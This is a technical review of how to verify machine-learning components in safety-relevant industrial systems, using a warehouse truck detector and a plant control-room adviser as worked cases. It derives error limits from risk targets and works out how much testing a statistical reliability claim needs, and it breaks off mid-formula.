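# Verifying probabilistic AI outputs and human oversight in safety-relevant industrial systems

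## Safety functions, probabilistic outputs and the two worked cases

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with equipment that has to act correctly to keep people from harm. A standard example is a machine with a rotating blade and an interlock that keeps the blade still while the cover is open. It comes from an introductory report by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2005), which publishes the main standard in the field. Such equipment traditionally follows rules that one engineer wrote and another can check. Factories, railways, process plants and nuclear sites are now beginning to use machine-learning components, which derive their behaviour from example data. Such a component can recognise a person in a camera image, which written rules do badly, but it will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list those errors in advance.

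Using such a component for safety requires verifying that its errors stay within a limit. If the design relies on people to catch some of those errors, it also requires verifying that they catch the ones that matter early enough to prevent harm. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that supervision works only if the operator can tell when to step in and can then bring the system to a safe state. The check on people is easy to skip because having a person in the loop already looks like a safety measure.

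### Two cases

Two invented cases serve as examples throughout. Their numbers are illustrative, round figures that keep the arithmetic easy, and describe no real site.

Case A is a warehouse with 50 trucks, each fitted with an AI person detector and running 4,000 hours a year. On average, each truck has one encounter an hour in which the detector must trigger braking. The fleet therefore runs 200,000 hours and has 200,000 such encounters a year.

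Case B is the control room of a process plant, where an AI adviser reads the plant data and recommends an action. One recommendation in 200 is wrong. An operator must confirm each recommendation before it takes effect, so the harm from wrong advice depends on how often the operator confirms it.

### Hazards, demands and integrity levels

Safety engineers used the terms "hazard" and "risk" before industrial systems included AI. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", a definition it takes from an international guide. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, a moving truck is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often trucks hit people and how severe the injuries are.

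A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the formal definition from the standard IEC 61508, which ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event". In Case A, the event is a truck about to strike a person, and the safety function is to stop the truck. The camera, detector, brake controller and brakes together perform this function, so detector errors are only one way it can fail.

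A demand is an occasion when the safety function is needed. A miss is a demand on which the AI component fails to give the output required for safety. Case A has one demand per truck per hour.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how dependable they must be, using four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level has two numerical bands. PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives its customers the following bands, each of which includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one.

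| Level | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Which column applies depends on how often demands occur. Pepperl+Fuchs, another supplier, sets the boundary at one demand a year, with engineers using the per-demand column up to that rate and the hourly column above it. Each hourly figure is the per-demand figure divided by 10,000, and a year has 8,760 hours, so at about one demand a year the two columns express roughly the same requirement.

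It is easy to read the wrong column for AI components because developers normally report accuracy per image or per encounter. If the detector in Case A misses one person in twenty, its failure probability of 0.05 per demand falls inside the SIL 1 band of the left-hand column. But each truck has 4,000 demands a year, so the right-hand column applies. There the same detector fails 0.05 times an hour, 5,000 times the upper edge of SIL 1, and the 50-truck fleet would have 10,000 misses a year. To get below the upper edge of SIL 1, if every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the detector could miss at most about one person in 100,000, or two a year across the fleet. Not every miss ends in a collision, and deriving an error limit (the largest probability of a given AI error that the system's risk target allows) has to account for that.

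### Random failures and design faults

Engineers who work with these bands distinguish two sources of failure. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes random hardware failures as physical faults, such as those from wear and tear, that occur randomly in time. A relay that burns out after nine years is one example. Systematic faults are errors in specification or design that make a system fail under particular inputs or environmental conditions, or when its sensor data is incomplete. For example, if a controller's designers forgot that two valves can close at once, the fault is present from the first day, and the controller will fail every time this happens.

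Safety integrity covers both sources, and IEC (2022) lists software under the systematic one. Engineers can calculate a probability of hardware failure from component data and test intervals, but for design faults they rely far more on development methods. In the IET's account, a safety integrity level rests on engineering judgement about which development techniques suit each level of risk. A SIL 3 label on a piece of software thus usually indicates how carefully a team developed it, and seldom reflects a measured rate of one failure in several thousand demands.

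A trained network does not fit neatly into either category. Its errors are systematic in origin, because the same network will get the same image wrong every time. Adelard accepts this in principle but considers it more practical to treat AI failures as stochastic, because nobody can precisely characterise the inputs that lead to them. Engineers then describe the network's failures with an error rate, as they would for relays.

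This is defensible as long as the randomness is attributed to the inputs and not to the network. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular network and its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose the detector misses 1 upright person in 10,000 but 1 crouching person in 100. If crouching people make up 1% of encounters, the fleet has about 40 misses a year. If a new shelving layout raises their share to 5%, it has about 119, even though the software is unchanged. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that performance tends to be weaker on rare cases because statistical learning sacrifices accuracy on them to achieve a low overall error rate.

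When a fleet shares one network, a fault in that network affects every truck, whereas a hardware fault such as a worn brake affects only one. A blind spot for crouching people therefore affects all 50 trucks on the same day. Adelard similarly notes that dividing a task among many identical AI systems may bring little benefit if one systematic fault can disable them all.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

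People call AI outputs probabilistic in at least three senses, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

People who call an AI output probabilistic most often mean that a fixed model is wrong on some share of its inputs. This is the meaning used in the last few paragraphs. The model involves no chance, so an engineer who replays a recorded image that it got wrong will see the same error again. Engineers estimate the error rate by counting errors on inputs that represent real use.

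The word can also refer to the confidence score that a model attaches to its output. The detector in Case A might report "person, 0.87", and the truck brakes if the score is above a set threshold. Designers can favour safety by lowering the threshold, which gives fewer misses but more needless stops. However, the score is itself a model output and can be as wrong as any other. Adelard finds little evidence of how such scores correspond to the probability of being correct, and concludes that operators should not rely on them. This strict position applies to scores that nobody has checked against outcomes. The literature on calibration addresses how far such checks can correct the scores.

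Some AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning they can give different answers to the same input. Many systems built on language models, which are programs that generate text word by word, choose each next word by a weighted random draw. An adviser of that kind could recommend two different actions for identical plant data. Adelard states that AI components, like any software, consistently give the same output for the same input. This is a fair working assumption for a frozen network under fixed settings, but it is too strong as a general statement about AI because it leaves out systems that sample their answers by design.

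A deterministic system can also look non-deterministic. Adelard notes that AI components may be more sensitive to input noise, so their outputs can appear inconsistent even when the signal is otherwise constant. For example, two camera frames of a motionless worker differ slightly in their pixels, and the detector may detect the worker in one frame and miss him in the next. Replaying the same frames would reproduce both results.

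The distinction changes what the figure in Case B means. "Wrong in 1 of 200 cases" could describe an adviser that always fails on one plant condition in 200 and never on the others, or one that fails on any condition once in 200 tries. An operator who asked again would often expose the second adviser's error but never the first's.

### Why there is no complete specification

Conventional verification compares a system with its specification, which states what the system should do for every input. A trained network has no such specification. Adelard argues that if engineers could write a rule that gives the correct output for every possible input, they could probably program that rule and would not need AI.

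An ML component instead has a short statement of purpose, such as "detect people in the truck's path", and a large set of labelled examples that specify the details. Whether a pair of legs visible under a rack or a worker behind a plastic curtain counts as a person depends on how someone labelled such images, if the data contain any. The National Academies likewise treat an ML component's correct functioning as specified by its data, and add that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Where examples are missing, safety rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels.

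There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Adelard says the output of AI models is often a "poorly behaved function" of the inputs, and reports that observers have found defects far from the edge cases where a tester would look. A network can also fit its examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies cite an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. The data did not rule out using snow this way, although the statement of purpose did not permit it.

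Specifications for conventional systems are also incomplete. The IET gives the example "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which seems unambiguous until the signal breaks down or a police officer waves the traffic through. A conventional system whose designers forgot such cases will also surprise its users, but an engineer can trace the surprising behaviour back to the requirements and see which one was missing. In a trained network there may be no such link to follow. The network is also harder to repair, because retraining it on the failed case alters its behaviour across all inputs and, according to Adelard, is likely to introduce errors elsewhere.

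A requirement for an AI component therefore cannot be absolute. Every real detector will fail the requirement "The detector shall detect every person". A usable requirement specifies the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the component is meant to work, and the acceptable level of performance within it. This is why verifying such components largely means measuring rates.

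Adelard draws a much harsher conclusion from the same facts. For all but the simplest applications, it considers the difficulty of defining expected behaviour and the limits of testing effectively insurmountable with current technology, and says an AI component cannot feasibly achieve the reliability of conventional software. Its argument supports the slightly weaker claim, which Adelard itself makes in its closing chapter, that nobody can at present show that an AI component is that reliable. A detector might be that reliable, but this helps a safety engineer little, because a safety function needs evidence of its reliability as well as the reliability itself.

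### Four roles for an AI component

The consequences of the component's errors depend on what it is allowed to do. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy, which can be read as four roles.

In the *information* role, the AI retrieves or combines data for an operator but makes no suggestions. Errors still matter because the operator bases decisions on what the screen shows. Omissions are substantially harder to notice than false readings, which may conflict with other instruments.

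In the *advice* role, the AI suggests an action or draws attention to something, and a person must actively accept the suggestion. An operator can usually check information against another source, but advice is harder to check because the range of possible advice is wide and the reasons behind it are obscure. The AI in Case B has this role.

With *limited control*, the AI acts by itself within a narrow scope, such as driving one actuator or moving one parameter up to a preset limit. An operator may watch and veto its actions. Because the component has few outputs, engineers may be able to list the ways it can fail (a false alarm, a miss, a value too high or too low), even though they cannot predict when it will fail.

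Under *full autonomy*, the AI plans sequences of actions across several interdependent systems. Nobody can list all those sequences or identify all the safe ones, so a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. Adelard expects such uses to stay limited to applications where every possible behaviour is demonstrably safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends that the nuclear industry first develop its assurance techniques on the other three roles.

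A model's role depends on how it is used. One of Adelard's examples of advice is object detection that highlights a visible person on a security camera feed for the operator. In Case A, much the same detector is wired to a brake, so its role is limited control.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which Egawa and Mariani present, sorts uses of AI differently, by their relation to the safety function. The AI may be part of the safety function, as in Case A; it may run equipment that a safety function without AI protects; or engineers may use it to design safety functions. Case B is closest to the second arrangement if a conventional shutdown system backs up the operator. Even then, the adviser's errors matter because, as the IET notes, an AI system can increase the number of demands on the conventional protection. Each wrong recommendation that an operator confirms may create another demand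 on the shutdown system.

### From specification to retirement

IEC 61508 organises these activities into a lifecycle of 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. A team first defines the scope, analyses hazards and risks, and writes the overall safety requirements. It then allocates those requirements among the available measures. In Case A, the team decides at this stage how much protection comes from the detector and how much from speed limits, barriers or marked walkways. Next the team builds the system, installs it and validates it on site. Operation and maintenance follow, and for any modification the team returns to whichever earlier phase it affects.

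Building an AI component consists largely of repeated rounds of collecting and labelling data, training, and testing. These rounds resemble the short cycles of ordinary software development, but an ordinary cycle typically adds a feature, and the team tests mainly what is new. Retraining can change the whole component, so in Adelard's view the team has to repeat all the tests. If the team keeps adjusting the data until the tests pass, the network may end up overfitted to those tests.

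The missing specification also changes the balance between verification and validation. The National Academies use the customary distinction, in which verification establishes that engineers built the system correctly and validation establishes that they built the right system for its purpose. Engineers have no complete document to verify against, and mathematical methods do not yet scale to large networks, so they have to rely mostly on testing. Human oversight goes through the same phases. A team that relies on the operator in Case B has to state first which errors the operator should catch, then test whether operators catch them, and test again when the adviser or the staff changes.

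The current edition of the standard dates from 2010. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence, though IEC marked the text as subject to change. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Updates are the most expensive part of the lifecycle. Adelard points out that merely changing the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, so any change to the data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation. A change in the surroundings can also require it, if the old test data no longer represent the site. Adelard therefore wants operators to establish before development whether they can afford to maintain the justification over the system's life,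 and suspects that for some systems they can do so only if they expect very few changes. A warehouse that rearranges its shelves every season, for example, would have to consider this expense before buying any trucks.

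## Turning tolerable risk into an error limit for the AI component

A risk target sets a limit on harm to people, such as how often a truck may hit someone. Engineers cannot test a detector against this limit directly, because collisions also depend on how often people step in front of trucks and on what else might stop the truck. They therefore work backwards from the limit to find how high the detector's probability of missing a person can be.

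### From the hazard to a number

The derivation starts with a hazard analysis. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes one for a detector that must stop a fixed robot arm when a worker comes near. The risk assessment leads to one top-level requirement, that a forceful collision between arm and worker be improbable. The paper divides this requirement into sub-goals and assigns some of them to the machine-learning component. In Case A, the corresponding hazard is a truck striking a person who has stepped into its path.

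"Improbable" then has to be expressed as a number. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, name two criteria that can be used to set it. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group, and positive risk balance requires the new system to do less harm overall than what it replaces. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes average human performance as a promising benchmark and cites work on self-driving cars with targets ranging from parity with human drivers to a hundredfold improvement. The assumed target for Case A is 10⁻⁶ collisions per truck-hour.

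A simple product connects this target to the detector:

accident rate = demand rate × miss probability × probability that the other safeguards fail

The last factor is the share of the detector's misses in which nothing else prevents the collision. Suppose each truck also has a laser scanner that cuts the drive, and that the scanner fails in 1 of 100 misses. With one demand an hour, the detector may then miss one in 10,000 of the people it encounters (10⁻⁶ ÷ (1 × 10⁻²) = 10⁻⁴). Over the fleet's 200,000 encounters a year, that allows 20 misses a year and about one collision every five years.

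Without the scanner the limit would be 10⁻⁶, so the scanner allows the detector to miss a hundred times as often. Any error in the scanner's assumed failure rate changes the collision rate by the same factor. If the scanner fails in 1 of 10 misses instead of 1 in 100, perhaps because the conditions that blind the camera also affect the laser, collisions are ten times as frequent as planned.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use the same kind of product for automated driving. They multiply the exposure to a hazardous situation by the rate of dangerous perception errors in it and by the share of those errors that end in a crash. If engineers lack evidence for the last factor, they can set it to 1 or estimate it by injecting errors into simulated drives and counting the crashes. The total is a risk budget, and each hazard receives a share of it. In Case A, for example,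 the hazard of a truck reversing into someone would need its own share. Part of the budget has to cover hazards that the analysis overlooked. Salay and colleagues suggest 0.6% as a possible basis for this part, because a standard list of pre-crash scenarios accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes.

The limit of 10⁻⁴ also has to cover encounters outside the ODD. Kläs and colleagues show the effect with the example of a traffic-sign classifier that may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. Since nobody can test the classifier representatively on everything outside its scope, they assume that it always fails there. If 0.05% of signs fall outside the scope, perhaps because the car has crossed a border, about 0.15% remains for the signs inside it. In Case A, on the same assumption, if 1 encounter in 20,000 happens outside the ODD, say in fog from an open cold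 store, these encounters use up half the limit. At 1 in 10,000, they use up all of it, and no detector could meet the limit.

Kurzidem and colleagues doubt that anyone can derive definite performance requirements for a model in this way at the start of a project. They prefer to develop requirements, data and model together over repeated cycles, and to renegotiate any safety requirement that the system cannot fulfil. They are right to doubt the inputs, because early in a project the demand rate and the scanner's failure share are little more than guesses. But if a team may revise the limit after seeing the test results, it can end up setting the limit at whatever error rate the detector achieves. A team has good reason to recalculate the limit when it gets new evidence about demands or safeguards, but not to relax the risk target because a test result is disappointing.

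### Why the unit is the encounter

Developers usually count a detector's errors per image. Suppose a person stays in view for 30 frames, which is three seconds at ten frames a second, and the detector misses people in 10% of frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing someone in all 30 frames would be 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, and the detector would easily meet the limit.

A detector would also have a 10% miss rate if it never detected one person in ten, perhaps those in dark overalls against dark racking, and detected everyone else in every frame. Its probability of missing a person in every frame would be 0.1, a thousand times the limit.

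Real detectors lie between these extremes, and there is good reason to expect their misses to be strongly correlated. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so a detector that fails on one view will probably fail on the next, nearly identical one. In their example, a laser-based detector loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and black surfaces absorb the laser. Tracking software, which links detections over time, then has to estimate the probability that the car is still there. The estimate is 11% if the software assumes independent misses with a probability of 5%, but 87.5% if it allows for persistent misses. Assuming independence can therefore cause errors in the truck's tracking software as well as in the safety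 calculation, because the software may discard a person who is still there.

How strongly errors correlate from frame to frame depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat position errors due to rain or snow as independent between frames, whereas a car with an awkwardly reflective surface causes the same error in every frame. A single correction factor would therefore not work for all conditions.

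Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, counted errors by both sample and event. They placed simulated stationary robots in real street video and checked whether a camera-based rule would have issued a stop when a pedestrian came within half a metre. In one scene, the rule missed 56.7% of the unsafe samples and failed to issue a stop at any point in 806 of 1,778 unsafe events (45%). The events averaged fewer than three samples, so the rule had few chances to correct an initial miss. The standard detector also performed poorly with the elevated camera, which makes these rates a poor guide to performance in a warehouse. But the safety calculation requires the event figure, which can't be derived from the sample figure alone.

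Detections that come too late must also count as misses. In the driving scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after 9 consecutive missed frames, and 5 more missed frames lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection frequency did. If a truck in Case A needs the last of the three seconds to stop, a first detection in frame 25 is too late. A testable requirement would be that the detector fails to trigger braking in time in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.

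Some teams use short sequences of frames as a compromise. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one frame (20%). This catches brief runs of errors, but the 1% of sequences allowed to fail could all involve the same few pedestrians.

Per-frame figures are still useful for choosing between models. *GateTrace* (2026), which counts how often tracking software misses a person crossing a line, found that frame metrics and missed crossings clearly ranked two trackers in opposite order in only 3 of 56 comparisons. However, the better tracker may still miss too many crossings.

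### An aircraft braking system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an error limit for a single image from the system target. In its case study, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in video from a taxiing aircraft, and the system warns the crew before they enter a prohibited area. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classes a faulty alert as minor and allows it 10⁻³ times per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause a hazard, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the AI component misses. Assuming two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours, the assessment halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

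The aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images of each sign. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. Pai treats the images as independent trials, each with the same miss probability *p*. The probability of missing the sign is then

Σ C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12,

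where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. He also derives a minimum of 26,393 independent samples to support the per-image claim.

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten thus appears good enough for a target of 2 in 10,000. This allowance depends on the independence assumption, which Pai acknowledges does not hold for successive images. He defends the assumption as a way of writing requirements and insists that engineers verify the system on realistically correlated images.

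That defence works because his requirements also include the limit per sign. The per-image requirement would not be enough by itself, because a network could meet it while missing one sign in ten in all 12 images, which exceeds the limit per sign by a factor of 500. A per-image error rate of 0.1 is a reasonable target for training the network, but only a test on whole approaches to a sign can show that the system is safe enough.

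### Limits for parts of the ODD

An average over all encounters can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the detector in Case A misses 1 upright person in 20,000 and 1 crouching person in 200, and crouching people make up 1% of encounters. The average miss rate is just under 10⁻⁴, so the detector meets a limit of 10⁻⁴. But a worker crouching at the lowest shelves is 100 times as likely to be missed at each encounter as a standing colleague.

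Such differences occur in practice. *GateTrace* reports that, in a sample of crossings two human annotators had confirmed, one tracker missed 8 of 18 people with low visibility and none of 18 with high visibility. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for warning pedestrians of obstacles, notes that a model could score well overall and still miss every fire hydrant, because people and cars make up 36.2% of the test objects.

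Salay and colleagues divide the situations into conditions that do not overlap, such as kinds of weather or lighting. They multiply the share of each condition by its error limit and keep the sum within the overall limit. For Case A the budget might look like this:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Limit on miss probability | Misses allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 94% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 |
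| Poor light, any posture | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 |
| Crouching, good light | 1% | 10⁻³ | 2.0 |
| Outside the ODD | 0.0018% | 1 (assumed) | 3.6 |

The total is 20 misses a year, which is the overall limit. This budget allows a higher miss rate where the detector is weak, and it depends on the mix of encounters staying the same. If crouching people rose to 5% of encounters and the share of upright people in good light fell by the same amount, the total would rise to almost 28.

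A team can avoid this dependence by requiring 10⁻⁴ or better in every condition separately. The average within the ODD then meets the limit for any mix of conditions, and no group of workers bears a much higher risk. However, the requirement for crouching people becomes ten times as strict, and test data for that condition is scarce. The uniform limit is probably still worth it for a warehouse that rearranges its shelves every season.

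Both methods work only for conditions that someone has thought of. Salay and colleagues recommend a guide-word analysis, in which engineers ask how each step of the vision process could go wrong. Kurzidem and colleagues give every element of their ODD explicit limits, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, and add a condition whenever the model turns out to be sensitive to something they left out.

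### A limit on false alarms

A detector that reports a person all the time would meet any limit on misses alone. Taiwo and Ekechi examined a stopping rule with a milder form of this problem. It ignores depth, so it stops the robot whenever a person is in line with it, however far away. With exact positions as input, the rule missed none of 73,026 unsafe events, so it would have met such a limit. But at least 68% of its stop decisions were unnecessary, and it kept robots stopped for 22 to 52% of the time with nobody near.

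With positions estimated from the camera, the trade-off is less extreme but still large. In one scene, a safety margin for position uncertainty reduced the share of dangerous moments in which a robot failed to stop from 40.6% to 15.1%, but it raised unnecessary standing time from 1.1% to 11.7%.

Needless stops can reduce safety. A truck that brakes hard may lose its load. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore a sensor with many false alarms, even when an alarm is genuine. Drivers may also switch the detector off, and if it is off for 1 encounter in 10,000, that alone uses up the limit in Case A. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore calls for requirements for a cancer-screening system to specify true-positive and false-positive rates together, and to account for how well human experts perform and how much checking is in place.

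False alarms need a different unit because they happen when there is no encounter to count. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allows a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image, but only after the radar has picked up an object. On a truck whose camera runs continuously at ten frames a second, that rate would allow 36 false detections an hour. A limit per operating hour is easier to interpret. For instance, one needless stop per truck in an eight-hour shift adds up to 25,000 a year across the fleet. The detector's threshold has to meet both the per-encounter limit and the hourly limit. If no threshold does, the team needs a better detector or another safeguard.

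### Whether an AI component has a failure rate

All these calculations assume that a miss probability exists, and many software engineers would object to that assumption. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that software faults are systematic, as when two parts of a program access the same variable at the wrong moment. The paper argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems behind the failures.

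Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid assigning failure probabilities to software and rely on rigorous development instead. According to *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020), there is no practical way to determine such probabilities for new software. The statistical method in IEC 61508 requires previous use of exactly the same software.

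The usual reply, which predates modern AI, is that engineers can treat software failures as random because the range of possible inputs is so large. A contributor to *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a history with first-person accounts, argues this while accepting that human errors cause software faults. Pai makes the idea exact for a fixed model by adding up the probabilities that each input on which the model is wrong will occur in use. The sum is the model's probability of error for a given operational profile, which supports Adelard's advice to treat AI failures as stochastic.

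Kläs and colleagues add that systematic faults contribute to the real failure rate of a safety function whether or not anyone estimates their contribution. An engineer who leaves them out of the calculation in effect assumes that they never cause a failure. Kläs and colleagues consider estimation particularly reasonable for learned components, because some faults almost certainly remain and developers have good techniques for estimating how often real use will trigger them.

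This answers the claim of infeasibility better for a person detector than for a conventional program. A team can record encounters in the warehouse and count the detector's misses, whereas a tester can hardly sample the rare timing that causes failures such as a clash between two parts of a program. The count is reliable only to the extent that the recorded encounters resemble those in later use.

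The objection about design problems still applies, because a miss probability cannot be used to tell why the detector fails. A detector could meet the limit of 10⁻⁴ and still have a blind spot that a few hundred more training images would have removed. Kläs and colleagues therefore add a second line of argument to the numerical target, in which developers must show that they have avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

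## How much testing a statistical claim needs

Seeing no miss in 10,000 encounters does not show that the detector in Case A meets its limit of one miss in 10,000, because a detector exactly at the limit would get through that many encounters without a miss 37% of the time. The test has to be long enough that such a detector would probably fail it.

### A test without misses

Suppose the detector misses each person with probability *p*, independently of all other encounters. The probability of no miss in *N* encounters is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A team that wants confidence level *C* sets this probability equal to 1 − *C* and solves for *N*:

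*N* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, the result is close to 3/*p* for any small *p*. The table also shows how long Case A would take to collect that many encounters.

| Limit on miss probability | Encounters needed, with no miss | Time for one truck | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 9 months | 5½ days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 7½ years | 8 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | 750 years | 15 years |

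A 95% confidence level means that a detector at the limit or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to meet the limit before the test.

A detector that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its miss probability is half the permitted limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without a miss. If its miss probability is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A team that expects its detector to be near the limit should therefore plan a test that allows a miss.

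### Allowing for one miss

The probability of at most one miss in *N* encounters is (1 − *p*)ᴺ + *Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. For small *p* this is about e^(−*Np*) × (1 + *Np*), which falls to 5% when *Np* is 4.74. One observed miss therefore raises the number of encounters required from about 3/*p* to about 4.74/*p*. In Case A, the team needs about 47,400 encounters, or twelve weeks of fleet operation. The detector that is ten times better than the limit now passes 92% of the time.

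The team has to choose this plan before the test starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one, and only then extends the test to 47,400 encounters, a detector at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the test again after a second miss raises it further.

Higher error rates are much easier to measure. If engineers check 20,000 recommendations from the adviser in Case B and find 100 errors, they can estimate its error rate at between about 0.4% and 0.6%. If an adviser samples its answers, engineers also need to run it repeatedly on the same plant data.

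### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers faced this problem long before they considered neural networks for safety functions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider systems such as flight control, where the target may be a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

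Correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input after one correction to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

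Redundancy can justify a claim of a very low failure rate without direct measurement, but only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more of them fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². To verify independence, engineers would have to observe how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. There is also evidence against independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

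Case A has the same difficulty. The limit of 10⁻⁴ assumes that the laser scanner fails in only 1 of 100 detector misses. To show this at 95% confidence from real misses, the team would need 299 misses in which the scanner stopped the truck every time. A detector at its limit produces 20 misses a year across the fleet, so this would take 15 years, as long as showing 10⁻⁶ for a detector without a scanner. The team can avoid the wait only by staging misses, for example by placing dummies where the camera is known to fail and checking whether the scanner stops the truck.

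Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, gave a rule of thumb for the limit of testing. After *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about even. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) repeats this rule. It follows if every failure probability is equally likely beforehand, since the chance of *n* further successes after *n* successes is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). So after eight weeks without a miss, the fleet has about an even chance of at least one miss in the next eight weeks.

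These arguments are decisive for failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, but they do not rule out testing a detector to 10⁻⁴ per encounter. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The fleet in Case A is a reasonable candidate for quantification because encounters are frequent and the limit is moderate.

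### What prior belief can buy

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft makers support claims of failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour by first examining the system's design to build confidence that it has few or no faults, and then adding a feasible amount of testing. Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. For the detector, the team expresses its belief about the miss probability before the test as a prior distribution, and the test results update this to a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that the detector meets its limit.

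When a test produces few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. A team using it states only what it can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the miss probability is at most 10⁻⁵", and then reports the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior that fits the statement.

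Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which prior is the worst. When the test has no failures, it puts all the favourable belief, θ, exactly at the stated goal, ε, and all the doubt just above the limit, *p*. The team's confidence that the detector meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ᴺ / [θ(1 − ε)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ᴺ]

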